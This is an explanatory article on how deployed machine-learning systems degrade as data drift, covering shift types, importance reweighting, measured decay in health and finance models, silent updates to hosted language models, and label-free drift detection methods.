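# Adaptive learning systems in the field: what changes after deployment, and the research it has prompted

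## What does a laboratory test hold fixed that the field does not?

Machine learning is a way of getting software to do a task from examples instead of written rules. A spam filter built this way starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and emails that people have already marked as spam or legitimate. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the filter's output mostly agrees with the marks. The developers then test the filter on marked emails that they kept out of training, and release it if it does well. After release, it sorts unmarked mail from senders the developers have never heard of, some of whom are trying to get past it.

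The field is the conditions of real use, which the developer does not control. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses "deployment" for the step that takes a trained system into the field, where its decisions take effect. A deployed adaptive system is one in real use whose behaviour changes with data.

### Three ways to adapt

With periodic retraining, developers gather new data for weeks or months, train a new version separately from the one in use, test it and release it. For example, an email provider might retrain its spam filter every month on the messages its customers reported. The parameters stay fixed between releases, and engineers call such a system frozen.

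Online updates change a system's parameters using data it collects while people are using it. Behdin and colleagues describe an algorithm that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. It keeps revising its estimates of what a match is worth, based on the outcomes of the matches it has just made. The line between online updates and retraining is blurry. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers use people's reactions to release a new model every hour and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues count this as online learning, although each model is strictly a separate release. For testing, the pace of updates matters more than the label, because a month-long evaluation can't be repeated for every model when new ones come out this often.

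Memory and context can change a system's behavior without changing the model's parameters. If a chat assistant stores a note that its user is vegetarian and adds it to the next question about dinner, the same model will suggest different recipes. A company can therefore truthfully describe its model as frozen while the system around it behaves differently from one week to the next.

### The number a test produces

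*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the whole discipline as relying on one trick, splitting the data into a training set and a test set. A system could memorise its training examples and be useless on anything else, so examples outside the training set are used to check whether it has learned something more general.

To state what the test measures, write f for the system, x for an input and y for its correct answer, the ground truth. A loss L gives the cost of an output on a scale from 0 to 1; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write P for the distribution behind the test data, meaning how often each pair (x, y) turns up in the source the developers used. The expected error is the average loss over that distribution:

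err(f, P) = E[ L(f(x), y) ], for pairs (x, y) from P.

With the simple loss, the expected error is the probability that f gets the next example wrong. Nobody knows P exactly, so developers estimate this error from the average loss on the test set. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) set out the theory that justifies this estimate in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*. If the examples come independently from P, the estimate is close to the expected error with high probability, and statisticians can calculate how close. For a filter with a true error of 1.58%, a test on 10,000 emails typically gives an estimate within about an eighth of a percentage point of the true error.

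In the field the pairs come from another distribution, Qₜ, which can differ from one day t to the next. Users care about the error on that distribution, err(f, Qₜ). Redko and colleagues give the example of a man who trains a spam filter on his office mailbox and then imports the settings to his computer at home. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the filter misjudges 1% of work mail and 30% of private mail. At the office 98% of messages concern work, so the test error is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%. At home only 10% do, so the error is 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 30% = 27.1%, even though the filter is the same and the correct answer for each email is the same. A test set a thousand times larger from the same office would have measured the office error more precisely but would not have revealed the error at home.

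How far apart can the two errors get? The usual yardstick is the total variation distance, TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Qₜ give to any one event. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on people who change their behaviour to obtain a favourable decision from an algorithm, includes the standard result for losses between 0 and 1:

| err(f, P) − err(f, Qₜ) | ≤ TV(P, Qₜ).

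In the email example, the distance is 0.88 (98% of mail is work mail in one place and 10% in the other) if each sort of mail looks alike in both places. The actual gap is about 0.26, so the bound is loose for this filter. A tighter bound would require knowing where a system makes its mistakes, because the distance is by definition the largest gap that any such loss can produce.

It also follows that a low test error guarantees an equally low field error for every system only if Qₜ equals P. When each input has exactly one correct answer, a difference between Qₜ and P means that either some group A of inputs is more common in the field than in the test, or some inputs now have a different correct answer. If the frequencies have changed, a system that errs on every input in A and on no others has a test error of P(A) and a larger field error, Qₜ(A). If the answers have changed, a system that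 gives all the old answers has a test error of zero but gets every changed input wrong.

If the distance were 0.02, a test error of 1.58% could not rise above 3.58% in the field, which most users would accept. But the distance is unknown on the day of the test, because the test set contains no sample from Qₜ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, presents a finer bound, in which the field error is at most the sum of three terms: the error on the training source, the discrepancy between the training inputs and the field inputs, and a term for whether any single predictor could do well on both the training source and the field. The last term depends on correct answers from the field, and Redko and colleagues classify the bound as having a term that nobody can estimate. The textbook also gives an impossibility result for inputs that never occur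 in the training source. Two field problems can agree on everything the training data cover and have opposite correct answers elsewhere. A learner that has only those data must treat the two problems identically, so it fails on at least one.

All this assumes that f stays put. In an adaptive system it becomes fₜ, and the distance between the test result for the released version f₀ and the experience of a user on day t splits in two:

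err(fₜ, Qₜ) − err(f₀, P) = [ err(f₀, Qₜ) − err(f₀, P) ] + [ err(fₜ, Qₜ) − err(f₀, Qₜ) ].

The left bracket is the change in the original system's error caused by moving it to the field. The right bracket is the change caused by adaptation, and it is negative if adaptation helped. If the man with the mailbox retrains his filter at home and brings its error down to 5%, the left bracket is +25.5 percentage points and the right is −22.1. To measure the two changes separately, someone has to run the old version alongside the new one and know the correct answers for both.

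### Six conditions

P and Qₜ describe what comes in. A laboratory test also fixes several things about the system and its surroundings:

- Developers choose the source of the inputs. After release the users choose, the mix shifts, inputs of unplanned kinds turn up, and the test error describes a population the system no longer serves.
- Every test example comes with its correct answer. In the field the answer often comes late, in distorted form or never, so errors can accumulate without anyone counting them.
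- The system stays the same from the beginning of the test to the end. Once it adapts, each retraining, update or stored note produces a version that nobody has tested.
- Outputs go into a table of results and touch nothing else. In use they alter what people do, and with it the inputs and training data that come next, which makes a feedback loop.
- Experimenters can reset everything and run the test again. A situation in the field passes, and nobody can replay it to find out what another answer would have led to.
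- A wrong answer costs a fraction of a point on a score. Outside the laboratory somebody misses a job offer in the spam folder or takes the wrong medicine, and every experiment has a price.

Some deployments keep nearly all of these conditions. Behdin and colleagues mention TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, programs for backgammon and Go that learned before competing and stayed fixed during play. The rules of Go do not change, the score is clear, and each game begins with an empty board. In ride-hailing, by contrast, each match between a driver and a rider changes which matches are possible afterwards, because a driver sent across town is no longer available in the neighbourhood he left. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, assumes an environment with fixed rules and the ability to revisit earlier states.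 Behdin and colleagues judge that these assumptions rarely hold after deployment, and they prefer a formalism in which the next observation may depend on the entire history so far and no history repeats.

A medical example gives rough numbers for how much accuracy falls when a test's assumptions fail in the field. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial by Andrew Bean and others in which members of the public consulted large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chat assistants) about medical scenarios. The models named the right condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors, 83% when the descriptions were in patients' own words, and 64% when the information came out over several turns of conversation. Real users who talked to a model and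 then decided for themselves named the right condition 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. The paper treats the total drop as a sum with one term for each failed assumption, here 12, 19 and 30 percentage points.

They warn that the split between the terms depends on the order in which one relaxes the assumptions, and that figures from a single trial may not apply to others. The 30 points are also a remainder, so they include the effect of anything else that differed between the last two set-ups. Still, the example shows that a developer can match the inputs perfectly and choose the wrong loss function, a problem that the comparison of P and Qₜ leaves aside. Better test conversations could have exposed the 31-point drop but not the rest, because the test scored what the model said and the trial scored what people concluded.

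One remedy is to state the conditions as part of the result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the deployment distribution defines the population an evaluation covers. Its model is automated driving, where manufacturers specify an operational design domain, meaning the regions, roads, weather and traffic in which the vehicle is supposed to work. A safety record from that domain supports claims about that domain, so if the domain excludes snow, a claim about driving in snow needs separate evidence. This is sound advice about inputs, but it helps less with a system that changes itself, because the way it drives can change even when conditions stay within the specified domain.

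### Early statements of the problem

Jameson, in *User-Adaptive and Other Smart Adaptive Systems*, defines user-adaptive systems as interactive software that spontaneously adapts to its individual users. Researchers on these systems ran into the differences between laboratory and field as soon as they had customers. In 2000 their journal, *User Modeling and User-Adapted Interaction*, devoted an issue to systems that had left the laboratory. In her *Preface* to the issue, Carberry wrote that assumptions that laboratory techniques will transfer readily to real systems "are rarely true". One of her examples is a family of tutoring programs from Carnegie Mellon University, which were based on the same theory of learning wherever they were used. The programs estimated the probability that a student could apply a rule and treated 95% as mastery. In a self-paced university course, the software could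 require mastery before it moved on. In public high schools it could not, because the curriculum had to fit into limited class hours. The university version also eventually had to tell a stuck student how to work the problem, whereas a school had a teacher in the room.

In the same issue, Billsus and Pazzani, in *User Modeling for Adaptive News Access*, reported on a personalised news service with about 3,000 registered users and gave three reasons why standard evaluation did not fit it. The data arrived in time order, so shuffling them into training and test sets would skew the results. Performance varied with the day's news as well as with the system's learning. The same reader might also label the same list of stories differently a week later.

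In Billsus and Pazzani's work, measured accuracy also depended heavily on how they determined which stories interested a reader. On the web version, readers rated stories explicitly, and 58% of the rated stories counted as interesting. The handheld version treated every story a reader opened as interesting and every other story on display as uninteresting, so 18.3% counted as interesting. Of the algorithm's top four recommendations, 73% were correct by the web labels and 33% by the handheld labels. Billsus and Pazzani attributed the difference mainly to how they had collected the data. For a firmer answer, they ran a live comparison, switching handheld users day by day between the personalised order and the news editors' order. The stories people opened were at position 4.2 on average in the personalised list and 6.7 in the editors' list, but the comparison covered only 50 users and 340 opened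 stories.

Machine-learning researchers discussed how to test deployable learning systems at the NeurIPS workshops on 8 and 9 December 2006 (*2006 Workshops*, 2006). Wagstaff, Drummond and Margineantu, in *Testing of Deployable Learning & Decision Systems*, asked for ways to assess learning systems on a real-world task, design them for safety-critical problems and examine the stability of online learning. Drummond, one of the organisers, complained in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that a paper now needed many tables of results and a closing statistical test to get into a major venue. Drummond also held that the discipline had ignored most of the advice in the 1988 editorial that first called for more experiments.

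*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes changes in data or operating context that degrade performance as common in production. Yet developers still do most of their testing before deployment, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). The exceptions it names are A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results, and canary releases, which send a small share of traffic to a new version before everyone gets it.

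## How does the world drift away from the training data?

Drift is any change over time in the data a deployed system receives, or in the relation it has to predict. To tell one sort of drift from another, statisticians split the joint distribution of inputs and answers into two factors, which they can do in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(x) is the frequency of input x, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct answer to that input. P(y) is the overall frequency of answer y, and P(x | y) is the frequency of input x among the cases whose answer is y. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that estimates what students know, classifies drift by the factor that changes:

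- In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of posts on two online platforms. A given post expresses the same sentiment on both, but the mix of posts differs.
- In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. During a flu epidemic more patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before.
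- In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. If a newspaper moves to another city, some of its world news becomes local news and the reverse, even if the articles stay the same.

Terminology varies, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that data stream researchers often call any of these changes concept drift.

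Label shift also changes how likely an answer is for a given input. Suppose a rapid test comes out positive for 90% of infected patients and 10% of healthy ones. In an epidemic, when half the patients at a clinic are infected, a positive result means a 90% chance of infection. Once only 10% are infected, it means a 50% chance, although neither the test nor the disease has changed. A system trained during the epidemic will still report 90%. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the standard correction, which uses Bayes' theorem to replace the old frequencies of the answers with the new ones. Here, the odds of infection before testing have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9, so the correction divides the old odds after a positive test, 9:1, by nine to get even odds.

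The repair requires knowing that the change is a label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. At the clinic, the share of positive tests falls from 50% to 18%. If this is label shift, 10% of the patients are infected. If it is covariate shift, a positive test still means a 90% chance of infection and a negative one 10%, so 24.4% are infected. The clinic can decide between the two from background knowledge, since infection causes the test result and not vice versa, but in other settings it would need some confirmed diagnoses.

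Real changes tend to combine several kinds of shift. A hospital that adopts a new diagnosis coding system can change both a model's inputs and the definition of the outcome it predicts. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) reports criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and uses a broader model that covers both.

Drift can also be sudden or gradual. Sudden drift happens from one day to the next. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. One stopped receiving scans after the description attached to the images changed, because the routing software relied on that description. Gradual drift builds up over months or years. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer demographics slowly change.

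Recurring drift usually follows the seasons. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, although the data showed no visible seasonal pattern. The timing of the drift affects how much history a developer should train on. In the same study, a neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year. But a longer history also contains more outdated data, which is a handicap after a sudden change.

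### Reweighting the old data

The spam filter did much worse at home than at the office because of covariate shift. Developers can correct for this in some cases. Suppose a program names the animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras, and it is right on 98% of daytime photos and 70% of night photos. In the summer test, night photos make up 10% of the total, and the program scores 0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 70% = 95.2%. In winter they make up 40%, and it scores 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 70% = 86.8%.

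The developers could have calculated the winter score without identifying a single animal in a winter photo. They need only the ratio of new to old frequency for each input, called the importance weight:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

If ℓ(x) is the system's average loss on input x, its expected error in the field is the sum of Q(x) · ℓ(x) over all inputs. That equals the sum of P(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x), which can be estimated from the old test data. In the example, each night photo gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.10 = 4 and each daytime photo a weight of 0.60 / 0.90 = 2/3. In a test of 1,000 summer photos, the program names 882 of the 900 daytime photos correctly and 70 of the 100 night photos. The weighted total is 882 × 2/3 + 70 × 4 = 868 out of 1,000, so the estimated accuracy in the field is 86.8%.

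Developers can use the same weights in training. A mistake on a night photo then counts six times as much as a mistake on a daytime photo, so training will lower daytime accuracy somewhat if doing so raises nighttime accuracy enough.

Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few examples now account for much of the total weight. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 500, so the 1,000 weighted photos are about as informative as 500 photos taken in winter. If night photos had made up only 1% of the summer data, each would have a weight of 40, and the effective sample size would drop to 61.

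Reweighting fails when new inputs had no counterpart in the old data. If 20% of winter photos show snow and no summer photo does, P(x) is zero for the snow photos and their weight is undefined. The old test can't measure the program's accuracy on them. If the program is right on 86.8% of the other winter photos, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69.4% to 89.4%.

Reweighting also fails under concept drift, and the developers get no warning. The weights depend only on how often each input appears. When the newspaper moves but its articles stay the same, every weight is 1, so the calculation returns the old accuracy while the real accuracy falls. The developers need new answers. *Shift Happens* describes concept shift as generally hard to adapt to, because the relation between inputs and answers has changed in an unknown way.

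*Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* reports on models that predicted which callers would hang up before anyone answered. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random caller who hangs up than to a random caller who stays, which is 0.5 for guessing. Models trained on basic features from before a period of staffing changes scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on later calls, worse than guessing. A change in the share of callers who hang up (label shift) can't explain this by itself, because AUC does not depend on that share. The researchers considered the result consistent with concept drift, a change in the relation between the features and hanging up. But when they added operational data on the call centre to one of the old models, its AUC on the later calls rose to 0.715, close to the 0.72 to 0.77 of models trained after the changes.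 Part of the apparent change in the relation therefore came from leaving out an important input.

### Measured decay

The best-known early failure is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. Google built it to predict the reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which came out about two weeks late. By February 2013 it was predicting more than double the CDC's figure, according to the abstract of *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?* quotes the paper's finding that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Estimates that are so consistently too high are easy to correct with even slightly old CDC data. The paper showed that recalibrating the estimates and combining them with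 the delayed CDC data would have given substantially better results than either source alone.

Vela and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure decay across industries. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it some time later. They measured decay as the ratio of the model's mean squared error on the later data to its error at the time of training. Although they chose only datasets without abrupt changes and models that started out well, they observed degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then broke down. In others, the typical error stayed low but the spread between good and bad cases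 widened.

The 91% comes from simulations on historical data, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading it as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The expected error of a frozen model depends only on the model and the distribution of the data, so it can't change unless the distribution does. This casts doubt on the argument by Vela and colleagues that ageing is separate from drift, which they base on a weather dataset where a neural network broke down while a linear model stayed accurate. Although the data looked steady, it must have drifted somewhere, and the drift affected the neural network more. Models can differ in this way because of how they make predictions. A random forest, for instance, averages answers from its training data, so unlike a linear model, it can't predict a share price higher than any it trained on.

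Measurements from deployed systems are rarer. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alarm thresholds. Besides AUC, he measured calibration, which is whether predicted risks match observed rates. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.69, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ about fivefold.

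| System | AUC before release | AUC from month 6 | Slope before release | Slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from medical images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration usually worsened before the ranking of patients did. In System A's first six months, AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while the calibration slope fell to 0.88. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have noticed little, although the number of patients above an alarm threshold could already have changed. The decline in calibration was associated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. These are associations from one organisation, and outsiders cannot check them because the systems are anonymous.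 The systems also came to overestimate risk on average. Some of that may reflect success, because a patient whom doctors treat early after an alert may never deteriorate.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, covered a longer period but used past records. They trained models to predict suicide attempts from hospital records in Massachusetts and tested them on patients from later years. They measured ageing as the difference in AUC between a new model and an old one, divided by the new model's margin over 0.5. Models trained on all the records available at the time lost 5.14% of that margin after two years and 12.1% after eight. Some of this loss may not be due to age, since the newer models also had more years of records to learn from.

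Xiong and colleagues also proposed a way to slow the decay without retraining. Their method fits a separate model to each past year and forms weighted mixtures of these models. It treats the mixtures that still work reasonably well on recent patients as plausible futures, then seeks the model whose worst error across those futures is smallest. This reduced the losses to 2.57% after two years and 7.65% after eight. The method relies on the future resembling some mixture of the past, and the researchers acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would need other measures.

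In finance, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught. A detector that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained detectors did 6.4% to 9.5% better, but they declined too. One trained on data from the third period scored 0.30 on the first period and 0.22 on the fourth. The fourth period was closer in time to its training data than the first, so the age of the data can't explain that drop. Fraud had also become rarer, which lowers F1 even if the detector works as well as before.

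A model's score may fall because the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) argues that existing metrics cannot distinguish this from a failure to adapt, and presents a dataset whose classes increasingly overlap over the years. The distinction matters when deciding whether to pay for retraining, which helps with an outdated model but cannot separate cases that have come to look alike.

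Some models hardly decay. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) compared a risk-assessment model trained once on 10,000 cases with models retrained before each of five test blocks. Both approaches averaged an F1 of 0.87, though the model trained once declined slightly in the last two blocks. In Vela and colleagues' simulations, some models of patient traffic and weather kept almost the same error for several years.

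*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* describes an intermediate case, using records from intensive care units in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. Of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death, 15 differed significantly between eras. But a model trained on earlier patients ranked later patients by risk of death as well as it had ranked earlier ones, because the changes partly cancelled out. The model predicted too many deaths among the later patients, but re-estimating one number, the baseline risk, can correct this.

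The amount of drift in a model's inputs does not show how much accuracy the model has lost. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) followed a loan model trained on data from 2008, using the population stability index, which is zero when a distribution has not moved. By 2009 the index was 0.506 for the inputs but only 0.014 for the model's scores. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) studied a model predicting which customers would leave a mobile operator. It reports that the share of correct alarms fell sharply by the second monthly step, and that the indicators of input drift did not explain why.

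Because models decay at such different rates, companies set their own timetables for updating them. In interviews for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, staff at a large bank said they updated their models of customer behaviour every month. Another lender updated less regularly and relied on basic assumptions about borrowers' psychology.

### Changes made by a supplier

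Many products now run on a language model hosted by another company, which can change the model even when the users and their questions stay the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways this can happen: the supplier can train the model further, store its parameters less precisely to save money (quantisation), substitute a smaller model that imitates it (distillation), or rewrite the standing instructions that come before the user's text.

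The change can also affect parts of the product that the builder wrote. Suppose a company uses a supplier's model to rate the urgency of complaints from 1 to 10, and its own software sends anything above 7 to a manager. If an update raises the model's ratings, a 7 no longer indicates the same urgency. For the company's software this is concept drift, even though customers are complaining about the same things as before.

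An early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of chance, while GPT-3.5's improved considerably. The paper attributes the fall partly to GPT-4 becoming less likely to work step by step when prompted to. A product whose prompts relied on step-by-step reasoning could therefore get worse even if the model had lost none of its underlying ability.

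More recent measurements suggest that such changes are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, it requested a single token (a word or piece of a word) and the probabilities the model assigned, then looked for shifts in those probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services. All but three affected models with public parameters, which users might expect to be stable, but that proportion means little without knowing how many of the 189 services ran such models. The probabilities can also shift without altering the answers users see, so a detected change may be harmless.

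A company that builds on a model has to test each update on its own tasks to find out whether the update does harm, and a single average score can hide that harm. For example, a company might have 1,000 test cases, 50 of which require output in an exact format that other software will read. An update raises the number of correct answers from 855 to 893 on the other 950 cases but lowers it from 49 to 30 on those 50. The overall score improves from 90.4% to 92.3%, while format failures rise from 1 to 20, each of which may halt an order or a payment. Chishti (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, proposes that builders write down how the model must behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block an update that fails in any group. In exploratory trials on several model versions, these tests found losses that overall scores had missed.

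A builder can block an update only if the supplier keeps the old version available and announces the new one. Chishti notes that hosted models change without a new version number. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in a company's compliance documents may then differ from the one its customers are using.

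## How can a fall in performance be noticed when correct answers are missing?

A company that tests a supplier's update on its own cases already has the correct answers to them. In daily use, the correct answers, or ground truth, often arrive late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of card payments, where a bank learns of a fraud days or weeks later, when the customer reports the charge. Ground truth can also take a lot of work to obtain. Some data centres use software to predict which disks or computing jobs will fail. *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift* (Poenaru-Olaru, 2026) explains that engineers have to investigate each failure to establish whether the system or a person caused it. Sometimes the answer never arrives, as when a lender turns down an applicant and so does not find out whether that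 person would have repaid.

How many labelled cases, meaning cases with a known answer, does it take to notice a fall? Suppose a system used to be right 90% of the time. Its operators label a random sample and raise an alarm if accuracy in the sample is too low. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and they want an 80% chance of an alarm (statisticians call this the power of the test) if accuracy has fallen to 87%. The sample size they need is

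n = [ (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.87 × 0.13)) / (0.90 − 0.87) ]² ≈ 670.

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that leave 5% and 20% in the tail. The alarm goes off if fewer than 88.1% of the 670 answers are right. At ten labels a day, the sample takes 67 days to collect.

Smaller falls take far more labels to detect. A fall to 88.5% takes about 2,600. If the fall affects only a group that makes up 5% of cases, the operators need about 13,400 random labels to get 670 from that group. The calculation treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure came from a test of similar size, each of the two samples needs about 1,400 cases.

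### Watching the error rate

Drift detectors automate this comparison. One of the best known is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It stores a window of recent outcomes, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. As outcomes come in, it tries different ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part and compares their error rates. If the two rates differ by more than a threshold ε, ADWIN signals drift and drops the older outcomes. In the original version, the threshold is

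ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ sets how often false alarms may occur. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 outcomes in each part, the error rates have to differ by 12.3 percentage points to raise an alarm. Lowering that threshold to 3 points takes about 20,000 outcomes in each part. The threshold is this high because the test covers every possible split, and any of them could show a difference by chance. Software versions usually use a tighter formula that accounts for the variance of the outcomes.

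ADWIN relies on getting the correct answer soon after each prediction. If fraud reports take 30 days, the alarm comes at least 30 days late. A rise in the error rate also doesn't identify the cause, since a larger share of hard cases produces the same signal as concept drift.

In a comparison that Poenaru-Olaru first published in 2022, ADWIN identified the exact week in which new trading rules changed an Australian electricity market. It did worse on the flight-delay data, where the change began on a Friday but ADWIN also gave false alarms on each of the two days before with four of the five classifiers tested.

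### Comparing the inputs

Inputs need no labels, so operators can compare this month's with last year's as soon as they arrive. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. For a single numerical feature, such as a patient's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative shares:

D = max over v of | F₀(v) − F₁(v) |.

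F₀(v) is the share of old values at or below v, and F₁(v) is the same share for the new values. With n cases in each sample, the test signals a change at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). This threshold is 6.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases per sample and 0.6 points for 100,000.

Comparing sets of images or long records requires a test that handles many features together. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity between pairs of cases in the old data to the average for pairs in the new data, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one case from each. The result is near zero if the two sets are alike. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend it for data with many dimensions. However, someone has to choose the measure of similarity, and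 tests can lose power as dimensions are added. All these tests compare batches of data, so recognising a single unfamiliar input is a separate problem.

Such a test can mislead as a performance monitor because a change in the inputs often doesn't mean a change in accuracy. Suppose the share of night photos from the wildlife cameras rises from 10% to 12%, lowering the program's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.6%. Few users would notice, but with 100,000 photos in each sample, a test on brightness will almost certainly signal a change. It would do so even if the program were equally accurate by day and by night. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the general point that tests on single features take no account of the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive.

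Pure concept drift causes the opposite error, a missed alarm. When the newspaper moves to another city but its articles stay the same, a monitor without labels receives only the articles and the frozen classifier's outputs and confidence. The outputs and confidence depend only on the articles, so these data have the same distribution before and after the move. Any rule for raising an alarm is therefore equally likely to raise one before and after the move. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will catch the drift 5% of the time, however much data it gets.

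Solozobov tested his combined indicators on a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, into which he inserted artificial drift. With simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days, the indicators detected every change that involved the inputs, but no concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Fraudsters have good reason to cause this kind of drift, because they try to make their payments look like everyone else's.

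### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, called its confidence. If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, so accuracy can be estimated without new labels. Suppose a model's confidence is 95% in 80% of its cases and 70% in the rest. Its estimated accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%. If only 65% of next month's cases get the higher confidence, the estimate falls to 86.25%. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, offers a method based on this principle.

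*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) estimates accuracy with a confidence threshold instead of an average. The developers take labelled data from before release and set the threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on that data. If the model got 10% of those cases wrong and 10% had a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 13% of cases in the field then fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 87%. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, but their relation to correctness has to stay the same.

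Both methods fail when that relation changes. After the flu epidemic, the clinic's system still reports 90% confidence in its positive diagnoses, although only half of them are now right. Solozobov notes that confidence-based estimates are typically too high under concept drift. Kopanitsa's hospital systems are another reason for caution, because their calibration usually worsened before their ranking of patients did.

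A newer approach compares the deployed model with other models that also fit the old data. If they disagree widely on new inputs, the old data don't determine the correct answers for those inputs. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses this disagreement to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, and criticizes earlier monitors for offering no guarantee against false alarms on harmless shifts. Its own guarantee has to rely on assumptions about how the data change, because no method can detect pure concept drift without labels.

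### Detectors compared on real data

Testing a drift detector requires knowing when drift occurred, which is usually unknown in real data. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), which evaluates 15 detectors, notes that drifts in real data may be noisy or hard to identify. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by shuffling seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserting a change at a random point. They tested 14 detectors, with 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of cases after the change, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

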